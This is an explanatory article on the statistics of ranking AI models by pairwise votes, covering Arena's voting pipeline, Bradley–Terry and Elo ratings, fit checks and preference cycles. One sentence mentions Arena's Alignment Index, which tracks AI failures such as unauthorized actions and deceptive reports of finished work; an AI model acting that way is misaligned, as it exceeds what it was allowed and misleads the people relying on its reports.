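# Statistical pitfalls in ranking AI models by pairwise preference

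## How pairwise votes become a ranking of models

Pairwise preference ranking orders AI models by how often their outputs win when a judge compares two at a time. The judge can be a person or another AI model. Each judgement is called a pairwise comparison, or a vote when a person casts it. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons it wins, against either one opponent or a stated set of opponents. A statistical formula converts the wins and losses into a rating, a single number for each model, and sorting the models by rating produces a leaderboard. Readers take the ratings as measures of quality, and sometimes of persuasiveness or honesty.

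Pairwise voting exists because much of what people ask of AI systems, such as writing a wedding speech, has no answer key that a program could mark against. People could score each speech out of ten, but one person's seven may be another's nine. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they ask voters only which of two answers is better because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow one grading scheme.

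Pairwise votes are most familiar from public chat arenas, websites where a visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Most are open to anyone, but some recruit specialists. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions, and *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 20,832 votes from researchers on answers that cite the scientific literature.

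Other leaderboards replace human voters with an AI model that judges answers to a fixed list of questions, which costs far less than paying people. Chiang and colleagues name MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as early examples, both with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. AI judges can disagree with people, however. When Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges against their researchers' votes, the best one, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the humans 65.1% of the time, compared with about half for guessing between the two answers.

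Researchers also apply the method to persuasion and debate. They show a judge two messages on the same issue and ask which is more convincing, or they have two models argue opposite sides of a question and record which side the judge takes. The same arithmetic turns these judgments into ratings of persuasiveness or debating skill.

### One vote on Arena

Arena is the best-known public site. It began as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

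Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends the request to two models and shows their letters side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask both for changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four buttons that end the exchange: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the click, so a famous name cannot sway the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes cast once the names are visible and votes in the mode where visitors choose the two models.

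The platform chooses which two models to compare, and it has not always chosen every pair equally often. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted some votes from people who came to chat with a single model, by turning a tenth of those sessions into comparisons between two randomly drawn models.

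The vote on the boiler letter must then pass several filters, documented in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena limits how many votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, and when it strengthened this filter in July 2025, the filter removed about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tried to find out which model they were talking to, for instance by asking its name; those came to less than 4%. Since September 2025 it has also dropped voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. Among the remaining votes, Arena gives less weight to common kinds of comparison, because otherwise models that have been on the site for years would count for more than new ones.

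Very little of the original exchange reaches the calculation. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program behind the leaderboard, needs three columns for a basic ranking: the first model, the second model and the winner. Both letters have dropped out by then, and so has whatever made the visitor prefer one of them. (An extended version adds measured features of the answers' style.)

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard after a week of voting, ranking nine models on about 4,700 votes. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard alone covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). In *$100M in eight months*, a note on a revenue milestone in June 2026, chief executive Angelopoulos counts more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. Arena earns its revenue by selling evaluations, and its customers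 include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

Arena now runs separate leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images and video, among others. Two recent additions use measures other than a simple count of which answer people liked. The Agent leaderboard, from June 2026, draws on behaviour during longer tasks, such as how often a user has to correct the model. The Alignment Index, from October 2026, tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive reports of finished work.

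### From wins to ratings

Say model A wins 640 of 1,000 comparisons with model B. Its odds of winning are 640 to 360, or about 1.78 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is about 0.58. The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses, gives every AI model a rating and sets the log-odds equal to the difference between two ratings:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = rating of A − rating of B

Here P is the probability that A beats B. An equivalent form, which some people find easier to picture, uses strengths instead of ratings. If A has a strength of 16 and B has a strength of 9, A wins 16 of every 25 (16 + 9) comparisons, which is again 64%. The ratings are the logarithms of the strengths.

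Differences of 0.58 make for an awkward leaderboard, so publishers usually multiply the ratings by about 174. That puts them on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

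The table is worth keeping at hand when reading a leaderboard, because the top places tend to sit close together. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Other things being equal, seven points amount to an expected 51 wins in every 100 votes that pick a winner. The model in fifteenth place trailed the leader by 34 points, which still leaves it about 45 wins in 100. (Whether the site has enough votes to be sure of such gaps is a separate matter.)

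Because the gaps in strength between models add, the odds multiply. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C at six to one, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. This makes it practical to rank 427 models, since 426 gaps are enough to describe all 90,951 possible pairs. The method assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength.

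Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every rating leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe this as a property of the formula. The votes determine the ratings only up to an added constant, so the analyst has to choose one, for example by setting one model's rating to zero or by making all the ratings sum to zero. A model with 1,500 points is therefore not 50% better than one with 1,000. Scores from different lists also can't be compared directly. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, topped the nine-model leaderboard of May 2023 with 1,169 points. In November 2026, a model listed as Vicuna 13B ranked 393rd out of 427.

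The 2023 leaderboard used the Elo system proper, which adjusts the two ratings after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted win rate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in rating. Wu and colleagues computed both Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings for their medical leaderboard. For Elo, they started every model at 1,000 and set K to 4. A favourite with a 100-point lead then gains about 1.4 points by winning and loses about 2.6 by losing. If it wins 64% of the time, as the formula predicts, its rating stays the same on average. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, announced a switch to fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which gave more stable ratings (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

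### Older than chatbots

Most of this mathematics comes from psychology and chess. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to build a measurement scale from pairwise judgements. His model uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, but the two usually fit data similarly (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Ernst Zermelo published the formula now called Bradley–Terry in 1929 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Arpad Elo devised the system for updating ratings that official chess rankings have used since the 1960s (*Modelling Competitive Sports*, 2017).

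Hamilton and colleagues list later applications of the formula, including college sports, journal citations, animal behaviour and wine tasting. The rules of chess settle who won, so any spectator would report the same result, while the winner of a wine tasting is whichever glass the taster preferred. The formula treats both kinds of result alike. The votes used to rank AI models, such as a vote on two boiler letters, are much closer to wine tasting.

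### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently repeated measurements would give the same ranking, and validity is how well the ranking measures the quality it is said to measure.

A ranking can be reliable without measuring what it is supposed to measure. If you rank the children in a class by height and do it again a week later, the order will hardly change, but it would be close to worthless as a ranking of ability in arithmetic.

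Arena's visitors seem fairly consistent, at least when choosing between two answers. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, so people were becoming harder to please. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This lack of a trend is good evidence that relative judgements were reliable over those months, while the rise in "both are bad" votes is a reason not to compare absolute verdicts from different years. Neither finding shows that the judgements were valid, because voters with a steady preference for, say, confident prose would also favour the same model consistently.

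The distinction also applies to the claim in Arena's FAQ that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable and representative. More votes reduce random error, but another million from the same kind of visitor, asking the same kind of question, would not make the ranking more representative. It would still measure only what those visitors like, since Arena's *How It Works* asks people to decide which answer "best fits your needs".

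An answer that meets a voter's needs may not be accurate. Clinicians should care about accuracy as much as any group of voters, and Wu and colleagues let them explain their choices, though only 153 of the 1,571 preferences came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. The sample is small and self-selected. Accuracy may also have come up less often because both answers were usually correct, leaving clinicians to choose on detail. Even so, most of the stated reasons did not mention accuracy, so a hospital could be mistaken in assuming that the top model in this ranking is the least likely to be wrong.

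## What the Bradley–Terry model and Elo updates assume

A leaderboard's ratings are the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable, assuming the Bradley–Terry formula is true. Software can find such numbers for almost any set of votes, including votes that the formula describes badly, and readers can't tell from the finished table whether the formula fits.

### Fitting the ratings

Suppose we compare three models, A, B and C, 1,000 times per pair. A wins 600 comparisons against B, B wins 600 against C, and A wins 550 against C.

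Any trial set of ratings gives each of those 3,000 results a probability. Write u_i for the rating of model i in log-odds units. Under the formula, i beats j with probability σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Multiplying the probabilities of all the results gives the likelihood of the ratings, and its logarithm is easier to work with:

log-likelihood = Σ w_ij ln σ(u_i − u_j)

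Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. The fitted ratings maximize this sum.

Any statistics package can estimate Bradley–Terry ratings, because the problem is a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of data with one column per AI model, holding +1 for the first model in the comparison, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. The regression coefficients are the ratings. The log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so a program that keeps increasing it will reach the global maximum if one exists.

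At the top, the slope is zero, which works out to a simple condition for every model:

wins of i = Σ n_ij σ(u_i − u_j)

The sum runs over i's opponents, and n_ij is the number of times i and j met. In words, each model's actual win total equals the total that the ratings predict. The ratings therefore depend only on the schedule and each model's win total, not on which opponents it beat.

Zermelo's paper of 1929 already contained a way to solve these equations by hand. It uses strengths, γ_i = e^(u_i), and recalculates each one from the current values of all the others:

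new γ_i = wins of i / Σ [n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j)]

In the example, A has 1,150 wins, B has 1,000 and C has 850. If all three strengths start at 1, the first round gives 1.15, 1.00 and 0.85. After several more rounds, with a rescaling each time, the strengths settle at about 1.22, 1.00 and 0.82, which puts A 35 Elo points ahead of B and 70 ahead of C. Hunter analysed this method's convergence in 2004, and Fang and colleagues describe Newman's 2023 rearrangement, which usually converges faster.

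### When there is no finite answer

Sometimes the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best-fitting rating. Suppose a new model has won all 12 of its votes, against a single opponent. Raising its rating always makes that record more probable, so the best-fitting rating is infinite. The same can happen with groups of models. If five new models have won every comparison with the older ones, the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite, even if the order within each group is clear.

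Ford proved in 1957 that finite ratings, unique up to an added constant, exist exactly when, for every split of the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. A single upset can be enough to meet this condition. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in the other, every rating gap between the groups fits the votes equally well. This is a risk for a leaderboard that removes its old models before the new ones arrive.

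The usual remedy is regularisation, which pulls ratings towards a common value. A ridge penalty does this by subtracting (λ/2) Σ u_i² from the log-likelihood, which penalises extreme ratings. Fang and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming beforehand that ratings follow a normal distribution, and that another common prior amounts to adding imaginary votes to the data.

The choice matters most when there are few real votes. If the unbeaten newcomer's opponent has a fixed rating of zero, adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss turns the newcomer's 12–0 record into 13–1, a lead of 446 Elo points. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 gives 306 points, and λ = 0.1 gives 609. All three figures use the same 12 votes, so most of the difference between this newcomer and the rest of the table comes from the analyst's settings. For two groups of models that have never been compared with each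 other, a ridge penalty makes their average ratings equal, which is purely an assumption. It may be reasonable, but leaderboard readers ought to know about it.

### Five assumptions

The formula assumes that one number describes each model, so it cannot represent differences in what models are good at. If A is better at code and B at poetry, their ratings show only how they compare on average across the prompts that visitors sent. A single number per model also cannot represent preference cycles, the subject of the next section.

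The Bradley–Terry model assumes that log-odds add across comparisons, which can fail even when everyone agrees on the order. If judges pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, however large the difference in quality, then A might beat B 60% of the time, B beat C 60%, and A beat C 60%. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds from the first two comparisons multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to one, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

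Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the probabilities of the votes assumes that the votes are independent. Fifty votes from one visitor who likes bullet points carry less information than one vote each from fifty visitors. If they are treated as equivalent, the ratings may still be roughly right, but they will look more precise than they are. Fang and colleagues add that the standard analysis also assumes that how models are paired is unrelated to their strength. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of paired models on Chatbot Arena, so strong models tended to meet strong ones. This does little harm unless the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong.

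Skill also has to stay constant. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, the fitted rating mixes the skill of the old and new versions. Judges' tastes have to stay constant too, but they may drift.

Finally, the model assumes that context does not affect which answer people prefer. The formula has no term for the prompt, the length of the answers or which answer appeared on the left. Analysts can add such features as covariates, as sports statisticians do for home advantage, but they can adjust only for features they have measured.

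Context can also make log-odds fail to add up. Suppose half of all prompts concern code, where A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, and the other half ask for poems, which all three models write equally well. The formula holds exactly within each half. In the pooled votes, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, which would imply that A beats C 84% of the time. The true pooled figure is 74%, because A beats C about 99% of the time on code but only 50% of the time on poems.

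### How the schedule shapes a bad fit

The three-model example has the same kind of shortfall. Wins of 60% and 60% imply 69% for A against C, but A won only 55%. No set of ratings reproduces all three figures, so the fit has to be a compromise, and the terms of the compromise depend on how often each pair met. The win rates in the votes are the same in every row of this table:

| Votes on A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted: A beats B | Fitted: B beats C | Fitted: A beats C | A's lead over C |
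|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 70 points |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 100 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 67.1% | 123 points |
| 100, 100 and 1,000 | 52.9% | 52.9% | 55.7% | 40 points |

When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit is off by five percentage points on each pair. If some pairs get more votes than others, the model fits those pairs more closely because they contribute more to the likelihood. A's lead over C is three times as large in the middle row as in the last row, although the voters' preferences are the same in both.

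The fit ranks the three models in the correct order in this example, but Tang and colleagues constructed a case in which it does not. Five players have a clear order of merit, and a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The second-best player would beat the third-best 60% of the time, but the two never meet. The second-best plays only the best player, losing 99% of those games, and the fourth-best, winning 70%. The third-best plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. Since the fourth and fifth players are almost equal, the fit places the third-best more than 600 Elo points above the second-best. More games on the same schedule would only make the wrong order look more certain.

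A balanced schedule removes much of this danger. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to meet, the fitted ratings rank the players by average win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. Such a ranking orders models by how often they win against this particular pool of opponents, so it may change if the pool does.

### Elo as a series of small steps

An Elo update is one small step towards the same fit, using a single vote. Let p be the predicted probability that A beats B, and let o be 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The usual penalty for a probability forecast is

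loss = −[o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)]

which is close to zero when the forecast was confident and right. Because p = σ(u_A − u_B), the slope of this loss is −(o − p) in the direction of u_A and +(o − p) in the direction of u_B. Moving both ratings downhill by a step size η gives

new u_A = u_A + η(o − p)
new u_B = u_B − η(o − p)

This is the Elo update in log-odds units. On the Elo scale, the step size is K, which is about 174η. The procedure is a form of online gradient descent, where "online" means that it handles the data one item at a time.

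A Bradley–Terry fit weighs all the votes together, so their order is irrelevant. Elo with a fixed K responds to the latest vote as strongly as it did to the first, and the rating never comes to rest. One can work out how far it wanders. Take a model of constant skill whose opponents are all exactly as good as it is and have fixed, correct ratings. Let x be the error in its rating, in Elo points. For small errors the predicted win rate is about 1/2 + cx, with c = ln(10)/1600, or 0.00144. Each vote then changes the error to

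new x = (1 − cK)x ± K/2

with plus and minus equally likely. The error shrinks a little and receives a random kick. In the long run the two effects balance, and the variance V of the error satisfies V = (1 − cK)²V + K²/4, so that

V = K / [4c(2 − cK)]

The standard deviation is 53 points for K = 32, a common setting in chess, and 19 points for K = 4, the value in the medical leaderboard described earlier. In November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard, so either setting could change the order of models that closely rated.

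Lowering K makes ratings slower to correct an initial error. At K = 32, half of the error disappears within about 15 votes, while at K = 4 it takes about 120. Elo updates also gradually discount old results, which is useful for a chess player who improves or declines. It wastes good evidence when rating an AI model with fixed weights, because the model's ability doesn't change.

### What happened when researchers shuffled the votes

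Many comparisons of language models still used Elo when Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested, in *Elo Uncovered*, how much the order of votes affected the ratings. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models that both started at 1,400 points, and replayed the same votes in different orders with values of K from 1 to 64. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When its win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering could rank the weaker model first, and a larger K made this worse.

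The variance formula explains much of this result. If two models meet only each other, every vote moves both ratings, so the gap between them fluctuates as a single rating would with K doubled. At K = 16, the gap has a standard deviation of 53 points. A true win rate of 55% corresponds to a gap of only 35 points, so the weaker model is rated higher about a quarter of the time.

Human votes showed the same pattern. On 400 prompts, the larger of two Flan models beat the smaller 64% to 36%, and their ranking held under every setting. Votes between two Dolly models split 51% to 49%, and the result was volatile when the votes were processed in a single ordering.

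Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orderings, with a small K for closely matched models. But if K is too small, the averaged ratings can still rank models in the wrong order. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. At K = 1, the average over 100 orderings wrongly put C (1,361 points) above B (1,343). At K = 16, the order was right, but B led C by only eight points. The error at K = 1 probably arose because B lost points to A from the start, while C played only B, so its rating was slow to fall after B's.

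Averaging over reorderings also does not reduce the effect of chance on the votes. A model with a true win rate of 51% will win fewer than half of 1,000 votes about one time in four, and reordering the votes does not change that total. If the aim is only to remove the effect of order, fitting the Bradley–Terry model does so directly.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Elo with Bradley–Terry on real votes. One dataset held 244,978 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 57 models, with anything from 954 to 30,416 per model. The other, from an evaluation tool called SLAM, held 2,858 comparisons of 11 models on a nearly even schedule. They looked at triples in which one model beat a second in most of their comparisons, and the second likewise beat a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept all three in that order in 77.29% of the Arena triples, against 68.24% for Elo.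 On SLAM the figures were 56.67% and 52.5%. (No ranking could reach 100%, since some of the triples form cycles.)

Daynauth and colleagues fitted Elo and Bradley–Terry to three quarters of the votes and predicted the rest. On the Arena data Elo scored 0.90 and Bradley–Terry 0.82, while on SLAM both scored 0.87. They argue that Bradley–Terry overrates dominant models when the schedule is uneven, and cite GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That is hard to reconcile with the fitting equations, which make every model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total in the votes used for the fit. The scoring method may partly explain the gap. It measures the overlap between predicted and actual numbers of wins for each pair and averages over pairs, so a pair with a handful of votes can count as much as a pair with thousands. The result is weak grounds for preferring Elo, and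 Daynauth and colleagues advise against using Elo to rank language models.

Their main reason is instability. Across 100 values of K, Elo's prediction scores varied more than those of the other systems they tuned, and the best K was below the customary 32. They also ran Elo twice on the SLAM data at K = 25, with 10,000 reorderings each time, and two models swapped places, each moving by more than ten points. A plain average over 10,000 fresh starts should vary by only about half a point, which suggests that the procedure did something else. For example, each reordering may have started from the previous one's final ratings, in which case the last few votes would still dominate.

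### Elo when the formula is false

Tang and colleagues partly defend Elo. They show that if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of votes so far, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight by at most a constant times √(N/T), for N players and T games. This bound holds for any sequence of results, even if skills drift or log-odds are not additive, but it does not cover Elo with a constant K.

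It also concerns prediction, and only relative to the best Bradley–Terry ratings. In the five-player case, those ratings put the players in the wrong order, and Elo would converge to the same wrong order.

Richer systems can represent patterns that a single rating can't. Some give each player several numbers, and the most flexible tracks the record of every pair. But Tang and colleagues found that Elo and its close relatives predicted results better in chess, tennis, Go and three other games. Most players in those datasets had too few games, about 125 each in chess, to estimate the extra numbers reliably. In simulations with more games per player, the richer systems could overtake Elo.

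### Checking the fit

The most direct check is to compare the observed and fitted win rates for every pair. If the model fits, each difference, or residual, should be about as large as chance would produce, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pair with n votes and fitted win rate p. Each model's total wins cannot reveal a poor fit, because the observed and fitted totals match by construction. In the three-model example with 1,000 votes per pair, A won 50 more comparisons with B than the fit predicts and 50 fewer with C, so the errors cancel in A's total.

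Dividing each residual by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up measures overall misfit. In that example the sum is about 30. Three pairs and two fitted gaps leave one degree of freedom, so the sum would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, and the formula clearly fails. With the same win rates but 100 votes per pair, the sum would be about 3 and the failure would go unnoticed.

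Some schedules make the check useless however many votes there are. In the five-player case, only four pairs met, and four rating gaps can match four win rates perfectly, so every residual is zero even though the ranking is wrong. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that the check is useless for any schedule that forms a tree, meaning that the pairs link all the players without closing a loop.

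Singh and Davidov's tests also add up squared residuals, though they developed them mainly for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as winning margins. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and planted two inconsistent triples. Their test detected the inconsistency in 82% of runs, compared with 8% for a classical test that counts cycles. In a separate simulation, they placed one weaker inconsistent triple among well-sampled pairs and gave most other pairs only a few comparisons. The test detected it in 11% of runs when it used every pair and in 68% when it used only the well-sampled ones. The exact figures won't carry over to win-or-lose votes, but the advice to concentrate on well-sampled pairs probably does, because arenas sample pairs so unevenly.

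Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry formula on 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena votes for 129 models. They used half of the votes to learn two extra features of each match-up, then tested whether adding these features improved the fit to the other half by more than chance, which should not happen if the formula is correct. The first set of features did not improve the fit significantly, but a second set, meant to capture how particular models interact, did (p = 0.001). Doubling the p-value to account for the two attempts still gives only 0.002. Another version, which used running Elo ratings as the extra features, rejected the formula far more decisively, but it would also be sensitive to changes in the models or voters over time. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops another formal test and analyses its worst-case performance.

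With more than a million votes, a test can detect departures from the formula that are too small to matter, so it helps to check how much they worsen predictions. Tang and colleagues used each rating system to predict every Arena vote before updating on it. The average loss was 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6611 for a system with several numbers per model and 0.6619 for separate records of every pair. Predicting 50% every time would give 0.6931. The more flexible systems did not predict better than Elo, even though these models had been paired far more often than any chess players, which suggests that the formula's overall misfit on Arena was mild.

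However, average loss can hide errors that change a ranking. Between two evenly matched models, an error of ten Elo points in the predicted gap raises the expected loss by only about 0.0004, which is the difference in loss between the first two systems. Yet a ten-point error is large enough to swap the models in first and second place on Arena in November 2026, which were seven points apart.

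## When preferences form cycles

In a preference cycle, model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No ratings can reproduce this pattern, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Where cycles come from

A single judge can produce a cycle by weighing more than one criterion. Suppose answer A has 100 words and four errors, B has 200 words and three errors, and C has 300 words and two errors. The judge overlooks a difference of one error and picks the shorter answer, but notices a difference of two and picks the answer with fewer errors. The judge therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles in people's choices in 1969, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) also cites studies of honey bees and gray jays.

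Cycles can also appear when every judge is perfectly consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Take three voters with these rankings:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one.

If three voters each rank three models at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers increases, assuming that voters rank at random but that some rankings can be more likely than others. Real voters probably agree much more than this assumes, especially when comparing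 a strong model with a weak one, so the theorem is a poor guide to how common cycles are on real leaderboards.

### Ordered but not additive

Many departures from the Bradley–Terry model involve no cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes the standard grades of consistency. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates.

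If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, everything depends on the third pair:

| A beats C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | holds | holds | holds |
| 60% | holds | holds | fails |
| 55% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

Only the last row shows a cycle. The models in the two rows above it have a clear order, but their log-odds aren't additive.

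Strong transitivity matters to any leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline. Where it holds, a better model does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so the choice of baseline can't reverse their order. The preferences in the 55% row contain no cycle, but they violate strong transitivity, and each baseline gives a different ranking. With B as the baseline, the order is A, B, C. With C as the baseline, B comes first, because B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 55%. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B.

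Bradley–Terry ratings can also disagree with the majorities when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 90%. With equal votes on each pair, the fit puts B about 72 Elo points above A, although A beats both rivals. Ranking B first is defensible, since its average win rate is 69.5% against A's 55.5%. But Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a similar case in which A is the best and the fit is misleading. A vote can split almost evenly because two answers are equally good, or because the difference between them is hard to see. If C's faults are easy to miss beside A and obvious beside B, B gets a higher rating because its comparison with C was easier to judge.

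On Arena, departures of this milder kind are well documented. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and votes between different models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which then decide the vote. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because the uncorrected ratings make that contest look too close.

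### What ratings do to a cycle

Now take the last row of the table, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The fitted ratings depend entirely on how many votes each pair received:

| Votes on A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted order | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | all tied | 0 points |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 100 | A, B, C | 105 points |
| 100, 100 and 1,000 | C, B, A | 60 points |

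With the same number of votes for each pair, each model wins half of its comparisons, so all three ratings are the same. A reader would think the models were evenly matched, although every pair has a clear favourite.

In the second row, A has 600 wins over B and 40 over C, which makes 640. Set B's rating to zero. By symmetry, A's rating is then some number d and C's is −d, and the fitting condition for A becomes

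1,000σ(d) + 100σ(2d) = 640

The solution is d ≈ 0.303. A's lead over C is twice that, or about 105 Elo points, so the ratings predict that A beats C 65% of the time, but C beats A in 60% of the votes. The third row is even stranger, because the order C, B, A contradicts two of the three majorities.

### Counting circular triads

The oldest way to look for cycles is to count circular triads, meaning sets of three models whose majorities form a cycle. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the count in 1940. In any triple that is not circular, exactly one model beats the other two. So if there are n models and model i beats s_i opponents, and no pair is tied,

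circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Four models that beat 2, 2, 1 and 1 opponents form four triples, of which 4 − (1 + 1) = 2 are circular. If coin flips decided every pair, a quarter of triples would be circular on average, or one of these four.

A triad count well below the coin-flip average shows that the judges share some sort of order, but the remaining triads could all come from noise. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% and A beats C 52%. With 101 votes on each pair, the majorities will form a cycle about 23% of the time. With 10,001 votes on each pair, that happens only about once in 2,000 attempts. Simulating votes from the fitted ratings, with the real number of votes on each pair, therefore gives a more useful benchmark than coin flips for how many triads to expect by chance.

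Okahara and colleagues also object that the count of cyclic triads need not rise as preferences move further from a consistent order. A triad built on majorities of 50.1% counts as much as one built on majorities of 90%.

Nor does failing to find a cycle prove that an order exists, since there may just be too few votes. Toyoda reverses the usual test and asks whether the votes are strong enough to rule a cycle out. With n votes on each pair, reversing a majority in which the winner took a share x of the votes has a cost of

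2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

For three models, the test statistic is the smaller of two totals, one for each direction a cycle can run. Each total sums the penalties for the reversals needed to create that cycle. A statistic above 4.23 establishes an order at the 5% significance level.

In the 55% row with 1,000 votes per pair, reversing the A–C majority would create a cycle and gives a test statistic of 10.0. Creating a cycle in the other direction would require reversing both of the other majorities, which gives 80.5. The smaller statistic exceeds the threshold of 4.23, so the order is secure. With the same win rates but only 100 votes per pair, it drops to 1.0, and the test can't rule out a cycle. For a longer list of models, the test uses the weakest triple, so a large leaderboard with many near-ties would hardly ever pass. The test also requires the same number of votes on every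 pair, which public arenas don't have.

### Splitting votes into a ranking and a cycle

The Hodge decomposition measures how large the inconsistency is. It splits the log-odds into a part that ratings can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. For three models the arithmetic is short. In the 55% row, the log-odds around the loop are 0.405 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C, and −0.201 for C over A. They add up to 0.61, whereas log-odds that came from ratings would add up to zero. The cyclic part assigns a third of that sum to each pair, and the ranking part is what remains:

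| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| B over C | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| C over A | −0.201 | −0.404 | 0.203 |

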